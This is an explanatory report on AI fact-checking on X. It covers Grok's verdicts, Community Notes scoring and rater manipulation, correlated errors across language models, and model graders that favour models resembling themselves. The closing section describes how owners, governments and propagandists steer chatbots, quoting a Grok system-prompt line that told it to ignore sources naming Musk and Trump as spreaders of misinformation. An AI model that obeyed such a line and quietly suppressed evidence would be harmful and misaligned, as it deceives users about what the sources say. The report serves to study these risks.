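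*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the first three months after X introduced the feature in March 2025. About 37% of the requests asked for information and 18% asked Grok to verify something. Others tried to draw Grok into a debate or get a joke out of it. Four in five requests were replies to existing posts. In the sample, 77% of users called on Grok only once, but the true figure is probably lower because a random sample misses many of a regular user's requests. A year later, tens of thousands of users were asking Grok for fact-checks every day, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

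### Two bots with different audiences

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) gives the largest count of these requests, but it is a working paper and its numbers have changed with each revision. An early version estimated almost 1.4 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841. The latest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests between February and September 2025, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*.

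In the February version, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Grok's ratings did not simply favor the party of its mostly Republican questioners.

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, at least one gave a rating between true and false. A user who consulted both would therefore often have a reason to hesitate, but would seldom see a direct contradiction.

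The latest version also compares Grok 3 with three professional fact-checkers whom the researchers hired to rate 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The February version used only 100 posts and found a wider gap. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

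By this measure Grok was nearly as good as a professional, but the measure is weak because the professionals disagreed with one another about two posts in five. Grok's errors also matter more than those disagreements, because a mistake by Grok can reach everyone who asks it about a post. If one of three fact-checkers gets a post wrong, readers of the other two are unaffected.

But Grok doesn't always give everyone the same answer. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025 and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. Mantzarlis lists later failures during breaking news, including Grok's answers about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran, but adds that its assessments may be right more often than wrong overall and may improve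 over time. An answer within a minute is most useful when the question is about an old rumour, because reliable reports may not exist yet during an attack.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers revealed which bot had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

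### How a Community Note gets published

X's other fact-checking system, Community Notes, relies on volunteers. It began as a small American pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021.

Any user can request a note on a post. If a post less than a day old attracts enough requests relative to its views, X shows those requests to contributors with a record of writing helpful notes, as *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) explains. A contributor then writes a short explanation with links to sources and marks the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0.

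A simple majority would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a statistical model, which Laprevotte (2026) sets out in *Needs More Ratings*. It predicts each rating as

baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A rater's generosity is how favorably they rate notes in general. The rater's and the note's viewpoint numbers are positive on one side of the main divide among raters and negative on the other. The model estimates both from who rates which notes highly. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoint numbers is positive, so the model already predicts a high rating, and that rating adds little to the note's helpfulness score. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet several smaller conditions.

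Suppose the baseline and generosity add up to 0.2, and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 rates a note helpful (1), and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful (0). Only a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 for the note fit these ratings exactly, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note fails both tests, and it would still fail if 90 of its 100 raters were at +1 and rated it helpful. If both camps had instead given it an average rating of 0.8, its helpfulness would be 0.6 and its viewpoint 0, so it would pass.

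The real model pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, as if about nine more people had rated each note and seen no particular merit in it. By Laprevotte's formula, a note whose ratings point to a helpfulness of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach a score of 0.40, and one whose ratings point to 0.5 needs 36.

This fits Goldman's rule about agreement, since approval from someone who usually disagrees is better evidence than approval from a rater who likes every note from one side. Raters from both sides could still share a mistake, and the model measures whether people find a note helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. In one study that Laprevotte cites, though, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

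Because of this caution, most notes never appear. Laprevotte reports that 9% do, on average 26 hours after the original post. He also examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every main condition except the helpfulness threshold. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. According to studies he cites, published notes have reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. However, most of the sharing has usually happened by the time a note appears.

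Manipulators can exploit the same caution. In simulations, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could keep a helpful note from appearing. Other research found that accounts could fake agreement between the two camps by building up a suitable rating history. Controlling Community Notes therefore takes a coordinated group, whereas an assistant's owner can control its answers just by changing its instructions.

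### What the two systems did with the same posts

Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes on posts that at least one person had asked Grok to check. They took a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 remained. A language model sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

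| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned posts with a public answer | At least 83% | 3.3% |
| Typical wait after the first question | About a minute | 7.3 hours, for notes that appeared |
| Can it publicly confirm that a post is accurate? | Yes | No |
| Whose agreement does it need? | Nobody's | Raters who usually disagree |

Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true. If those verdicts are roughly right, a post that people doubt is about as likely to be accurate as false.

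Community Notes can't help people who doubt accurate posts, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading, a rule Wack and Warren found in the system's published code. Contributors had still written 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample. Raters called these notes helpful more often than notes that criticised posts (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X displayed none of them. Professional fact-checkers also concentrate on falsehoods. Across 39 organisations, they rated the claim true in only 8% of verdicts. So when Grok confirms that a post is accurate, it does something the older systems rarely do, and that would still be the case if X displayed notes faster.

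The 51.4% figure describes Grok's verdicts and doesn't show how many of the posts were true. As a check, Wack and Warren put 600 of the requests to one of Perplexity's search models. Where that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This rules out Grok answering at random or always saying yes, but it wouldn't expose mistakes that both models make.

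Of Grok's answers, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. About 70% of the answers therefore gave readers nothing specific to check, and anyone who believed one was using Grok as an arbiter. They could have asked a follow-up question, but most users in Bobek and colleagues' sample appeared only once.

A displayed note appears under the post for every reader, but Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone but the person who asked. Wack and Warren counted about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note, though a single note on a popular post could easily have more readers than those thirty answers combined. Grok's influence comes from a very large number of separate answers, each with few readers, so a bias in it would be hard to notice from any one thread.

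It is still unclear whether Grok is replacing Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues found that the two systems covered few of the same posts, and that a request to Grok did not predict whether volunteers would later correct the post. They concluded that the two complement each other. But Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou which found that, in the three months after Grok's launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than the trend from the previous three months would predict.

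Anything else that changed on X that spring could have contributed to the decline. Yet both results could be right, since volunteers could lose interest in the whole programme even if Grok rarely answers questions about the posts they would have corrected. If Grok did replace the notes, some corrections would disappear. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, in the first version of Renault and colleagues' paper, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes found misleading.

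### AI writers and human judges

Since 2025, X has also let developers run AI programs that write Community Notes. People still rate the notes, so judging stays separate from drafting, which AI does quickly and cheaply.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the first large evaluation of AI-written notes. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes with enough ratings for a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Raters who disliked an AI note most often said that the post didn't need one.

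Part of this advantage probably comes from the choice of posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field evaluation of AI-written notes, explains that AI writers have to wait until users have flagged a post. The delay means their notes get fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes, but it also directs them to posts that people already suspect. Even so, the study found that raters on the left, right and in the middle all rated AI notes more favourably than human ones.

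The Columbia Journalism Review gave a less favorable account, reporting that raters seemed to find AI and human notes helpful about equally often, and that quality depended heavily on who had designed the bot. An average for AI notes may therefore mostly reflect the few developers whose bots write the most notes.

A few AI accounts now write a large share of the notes readers see. AI accounts wrote about 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and roughly 18% in early January. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Even if those eight wrote equal numbers and each of the others wrote very few, the effective number of writers would be at most 32. Human writing was already uneven in 2024, when the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes, but that 1% was many more than eight people.

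People still decide which of these notes appear, and a slanted note needs approval from raters in both camps. This is a safeguard against capture of the writers, but raters can only approve notes that someone has written. If eight accounts write half of the visible notes, their developers strongly influence which falsehoods get corrected and which sources readers see cited. Several of the accounts could also be using the same model.

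R Street suggests directing raters towards writers whose notes usually succeed, because AI notes need only 304 ratings for each one displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. This would get more corrections published, but it would also create cumulative advantage. Notes can't appear without enough ratings, so writers with a good record would get the attention that newcomers need to build one. X could limit the problem by reserving some ratings for new writers, much as Pandey and colleagues proposed for new web pages.

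The R Street Institute reports that X has since added Collaborative Notes, in which AI drafts a note and people review and refine it before rating it. This gives people some influence over the draft as well as the verdict, though they may be less likely to notice what a fluent first draft leaves out.

### One arbiter for everyone, or one for each camp

If most people on X come to rely on Grok, its mistakes will reach all of them. If Republicans ask Grok and Democrats ask something else, each group will have its own fact-checker and may stop accepting the other's conclusions. The partisan split that Renault and colleagues found is some evidence for the second outcome.

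People also tend to choose fact-checkers that share their politics in experiments. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from the same OpenAI model. They told each to take its side's point of view and limited its searches to that side's outlets, but also told it to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. When 293 Americans could choose between the two after seeing examples of their sources, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, so the two groups were far from equal in size.

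AI assistants can disagree almost completely when a question has no factual answer. Shortly before the 2026 American midterms, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge, which forced them to take sides. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). They agreed in fewer than 10% of races. Grok's searches often turned up conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of answers, alongside nonpartisan sites. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

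The bots differ much less on questions of fact. Renault and colleagues found that they flatly disagreed on fewer than one post in seven. Mantzarlis reports that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, which Musk has disparaged. In He and colleagues' experiments, the two bots searched different outlets but labelled most headlines correctly. The left-leaning bot's accuracy was about 88% to 91%, and the right-leaning bot's was 80% to 91%. Although the audience is divided, the bots mostly reach the same verdicts, partly from the same evidence. Two camps that each trust their own bot could therefore believe the same error and take the other side's agreement as confirmation.

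People can also believe bots that seem politically opposed to them. He and colleagues had participants rate their trust in headlines from 1 to 5 before and after talking to a bot. In the first experiment, 412 people each used two bots. When a bot correctly judged a headline true, trust in that headline rose by 0.93 points on average. Whether the bot seemed politically close to the person mattered little, except for true headlines that the person found politically unwelcome.

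But when a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Calling a false headline true raised trust by only 0.45 points. Participants had to use the bot before giving their second rating, so people scrolling through X may pay less attention to it. Still, these results suggest that choosing a friendly fact-checker affects which verdicts people see more than whether they believe them.

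In an experiment by Renault and colleagues, the name Grok divided Republicans and Democrats, which seems to conflict with the results from He and colleagues. The brand may explain the difference, because the bots in the study by He and colleagues had no famous owner, while many Americans have strong opinions about Musk, who can change how Grok answers. If people judge an assistant by its owner, sorting could increase even if the assistants' factual verdicts stay the same.

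The camps could be countries as well as American parties. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026), a commentary in a Harvard journal, warns that fact-checking is often part of partisan or state-aligned systems. A government that promotes its own assistant could leave its citizens with a single arbiter of truth, even though the world has several.

I think the evidence from X so far fits better with users splitting between bots than with the bots disagreeing about the facts, though much of it comes from 2025, and companies can change their assistants quickly. Community Notes instead shows everyone the same note, but only after people from rival camps have approved it. About 97% of the posts that people ask Grok about have no displayed note, so most people who want an answer still have to get it from a bot of their choice.

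## When different models make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts one assistant's verdict can ask several and believe the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed when this works for a question with two possible answers, a result now called the *jury theorem*. If equally good judges are each right more than half the time and err independently, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as more judges join.

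If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. All three are wrong 0.1% of the time, and exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single judge.

The theorem works in reverse for judges who are usually wrong. If each of three judges is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. This can happen to good judges on particular questions, when a common misconception fools most of them.

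### How many judges a panel is worth

Most real panels fall somewhere between independence and copying. To measure where, write 1 for each question a judge gets wrong and 0 for each one the judge gets right. The error correlation, r, is the ordinary correlation between two judges' lists. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. If each judge is wrong a fraction p of the time, the chance that both are wrong is

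p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated, and 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a more general version of this calculation for judges with different error rates.

If two such judges agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that both are wrong is 1.2% when r is 0, 6% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 1. At r = 0.5, the second opinion removes less than half as much risk as an independent one would.

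For a panel of n judges, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of their errors by n. A correlation of r between their errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each judge's errors overlap with those of n − 1 others. At r = 0.5, five judges are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 1/r, or 2.

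This number doesn't depend on market shares, unlike the effective number of assistants. Ten assistants with equal audiences would count as ten competitors even if they all ran on one model, but as only about one independent judge.

A majority vote among independent judges can also be less accurate than one better judge. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, which is worse than a single judge who is right 95% of the time. A majority of five such judges is right 94.2% of the time, and it takes seven to beat the single judge. A user with one excellent assistant may therefore do best to ask only that one. But they would need to know which assistant is excellent at judging sources, and they rarely get the feedback to find out.

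### Sharing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard on the AI platform Hugging Face. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairings.

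On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

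On both leaderboards, models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, so were models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, regardless of which company made them. On Helm, the researchers estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%.

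Developers often use models to grade other models because human graders are slow and expensive, but shared mistakes distort the results. Suppose a grader would get 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and everything else wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions they both miss, the grader marks those 12 as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A perfect model would score only 80, because the grader would mark its other 20 answers wrong. When Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high, especially those from the grader's own company, and stronger ones scored too low.

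They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants should get none, because accurate firms would all turn down someone who didn't fit the job.

Kim and colleagues' 60% and the formula's r measure different things, so the 60% does not mean that r = 0.6. The 60% is how often two models gave the same answer on questions they both got wrong, while r depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the matching rate would be 100% even if r were 0. Two models could also fail on exactly the same questions, giving an r of 1, but choose different wrong options every time.

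The matching rate also depends on how often models choose each wrong option. If one of three wrong options accounts for 75% of all errors and the other two split the rest equally, two models that err independently will still match 59% of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong options. If every model on a panel chooses the same wrong option, the panel will still get the answer wrong, but the cause may be the question more than any special similarity between two models.

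Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy in another way. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. They calculated

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. Their version treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is in each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

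Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for actual accuracy. One grader from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger model from Meta correct on 67%, although the Meta model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A user who asks one assistant whether to believe another could encounter the same bias.

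### Measurements on newer models

Both studies used models that are now at least a year and a half old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average r was 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. By the formula above, the 15 models were worth about 2.0 independent judges on the standard tests and 2.4 on the harder one. Choosing models from different companies helped only slightly. On the standard tests, r was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies.

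In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got much the same result with nine somewhat older models from seven companies. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. With an average r of 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tests, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

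Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models had erred independently, that figure would have been about 0.02%. A user who saw nine assistants agree would have been far too confident in the answer, like investors who took a second triple-A rating as confirmation. Asking the models to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising r to 0.46.

Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same tests. This comparison favors the people because the answer key came from the same group, so any misconception that most of them shared counted as the right answer.

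The gap looks even wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The true difference may be smaller, because the human figure comes from an earlier study and a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

A majority vote can also reject correct answers that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong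 on 172 questions. Very few users could notice a mistake about an obscure script, and a user who checked one of these answers with another of the four models would have seen the same mistake.

Chen also found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) on a mathematics test. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

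Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often a whole panel fails. For example, suppose two panels of three judges (A, B and C) each answer four questions.

| Question | Who is wrong in panel 1 | Who is wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nobody |
| 2 | B | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | B and C |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one, so r is 0 for every pair. But the majority is wrong once in panel 1 and three times in panel 2. Only panel 1 has a question that every judge gets wrong. The effective number of judges is 3 for both panels, so although it is a useful summary of how much judges overlap, it doesn't fully determine how often their majority will be wrong.

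### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Models also converge on questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. Most metaphors about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

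Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they will score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas passed the 80% similarity threshold. Pairs from Jiang and colleagues' data passed it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so the results don't show that models are more alike than people.

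Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest were spread over dozens of images instead of forming a second group. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt increased the variety. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the two groups more cautiously, as regions visible in a two-dimensional plot.

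In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) used a test that needs no similarity score. When 44 models had to pick any word, 41% of their answers were "serendipity". When they had to name a tree, 94% said oak. In four large model families, later releases gave the most common answers more often, although the latest flagship models partly reversed this trend.

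These answers show that models from different companies can tend towards the same answer when nothing in the question favours it. They aren't shared errors, since none of them is wrong. A similar shared tendency could explain why several assistants agree about a website when they have little information on it.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

*Monoculture* means that many decisions rest on the same system, or on systems that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm without any such disaster, even when the shared system is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

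In their main model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two useless. Each firm's own interviewers rank the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. An algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, so it is more accurate than either firm's interviewers.

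If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so one of them gets the excellent candidate 80% of the time. If both use their own interviewers, the firm that chooses first gets her 50% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm gets her 62.5% of the time, because its interviewers rank her first 50% of the time and second 25% of the time, and in half of the cases where they rank her second, the first firm has already hired the person ranked above her. Overall, one of the two firms gets her 81.25% of the time.

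Each firm nevertheless has a reason to adopt the algorithm. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| This firm uses its interviewers | 37.5% | 40.6% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and end up at 40%, though they would have reached 40.6% if both had kept their interviewers. Because they share a list, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake instead of getting a chance to correct it.

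The loss from firms sharing a hiring algorithm is often small. It was about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the interviewers, sharing it does no harm overall. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing never makes a difference.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the firms together still get at least half of the best possible total value. (This Kleinberg is not the one who wrote the 2021 paper.) The guarantee holds if every source of advice is more likely than not to rank the better of two candidates higher. A systematically biased algorithm can break that condition, and if the bias is severe enough, there is no limit on the loss.

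Peng and Garg (2023) replied in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* with a model of many firms and many applicants. An applicant gets a job if at least one firm gives them a high enough score. When firms judge independently, one low score hardly hurts a strong applicant, who has many other chances. With enough firms, almost everyone hired is among the best, provided that very large errors are rare. The case against monoculture is therefore stronger for firms than in the two-firm model.

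For applicants the result is more mixed. Anyone who passes a shared algorithm passes at every firm and can take their favourite job, so those who are hired do better on average. Because the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture doesn't increase the number of people left without one, but it changes which people those are. Some good applicants become more likely to get their first choice and less likely to get any job.

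Believing a report is different from hiring because any number of people can believe the same true report. Readers who share an accurate assistant aren't competing with one another, so the hiring argument gives them no reason to switch to a less accurate one. The argument applies better to newsrooms, which compete for stories and can follow up only a few tips. If ten newsrooms use the same assistant and it wrongly dismisses a source, none of them will investigate, whereas one might if they used ten different methods.

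### Whether several models slow knowledge collapse

Models increasingly train on text that other models wrote, so they could reinforce the mistakes they share. Researchers call a slide towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas *knowledge collapse*. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this collapse happens more slowly with several models than with one.

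Researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its own part. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and shared out as training material for the next round. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text outside their training data.

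A single model did best at first because it had all the text, but it deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly because each had only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved over time. Four models did best on average over the ten rounds. The benefit of having several models grew when the researchers used larger models and more text, and it remained when they replaced 10% of the machine-written text with real text in every round.

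These models had at most about 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), probably thousands of times fewer than leading models have. Predicting Wikipedia text is also different from getting facts right. The copies differed because they learned from separate texts, whereas the leading companies train on much the same web pages. Having more companies would bring the benefit Hodel and West found only if the companies trained their models on different material.

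### Telling shared truth from shared error

Models that become more accurate should agree more, because most factual questions have one right answer. Some answers counted as shared errors may also be correct, because the answer key itself can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models in one comparison got the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions wrong. The models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The paper lists flawed questions as a possible cause, alongside shared misconceptions and similar training data.

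As Goldman argued, agreement counts for more when the judges have separate evidence, for example if one model found a court record and another found a company's accounts. It also counts for more when there are many possible wrong answers. Two assistants can easily both call a site unreliable by coincidence, but if both report that a court fined its owner on a certain day, either the fine is real or they relied on the same mistaken source. A user can sometimes find out which by asking each assistant for its source.

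Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors that can be detected without an answer key. They gave models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asked about each claim separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

Suppose two models answer 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. Counting contradictions therefore proves at least six shared errors but can't reveal the other four. Gorbett and colleagues proved that nobody can establish a higher minimum from these answers alone.

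In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. In the models' written answers, between 30% and 78% of the shared errors showed up as contradictions. This share would be lower for models that answer more consistently, so checking for contradictions is least informative for the assistants that seem most dependable.

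Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, errors were less correlated between families (r = 0.26) than within them (r = 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It depended about as much on how often each model was wrong as on how closely the two models' errors matched.

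Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise shared errors from a model's internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it picked out the error 82% of the time on familiar kinds of questions and about 65% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The detector had to learn from examples with known answers, and it needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of ChatGPT or Gemini don't have.

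Testing the models on a small set of questions with known answers would reveal much more than any of this. Kohli found that about 200 of these were enough for a stable estimate of a panel's effective number of judges. Such questions are easy to collect for arithmetic or law. For the credibility of news sites, the answers would have to come from human raters, and the estimate would miss any mistakes the raters shared with the models.

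## Attempts to steer what chatbots say: owners, governments and propagandists

Some chatbot errors are deliberate, unlike the unplanned errors that models from different companies share. Owners, governments and propagandists all have reasons to want particular answers from an assistant. They can influence those answers through training, which shapes the model itself; through the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation and can change in minutes; and through the web pages that the assistant retrieves for individual answers, since anyone can publish a page.

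An owner can use all three. A government can give orders to owners, or control the press that models learn from. An outsider can usually only publish pages and hope that assistants find them or models train on them.

### Grok's instructions

The best-documented cases involve Grok, partly because it answers in public on X. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left Grok's system prompt open for users to read, and in February 2025 they noticed a line telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it once users complained.

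The line removed the evidence for one conclusion without specifying what Grok should conclude, so a user who asked whether Musk spread misinformation would have got what looked like a fair reading of the sources.

Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had adjusted the model itself. A general update might also explain it, since Grok had become more cautious about climate change too, and nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was right.

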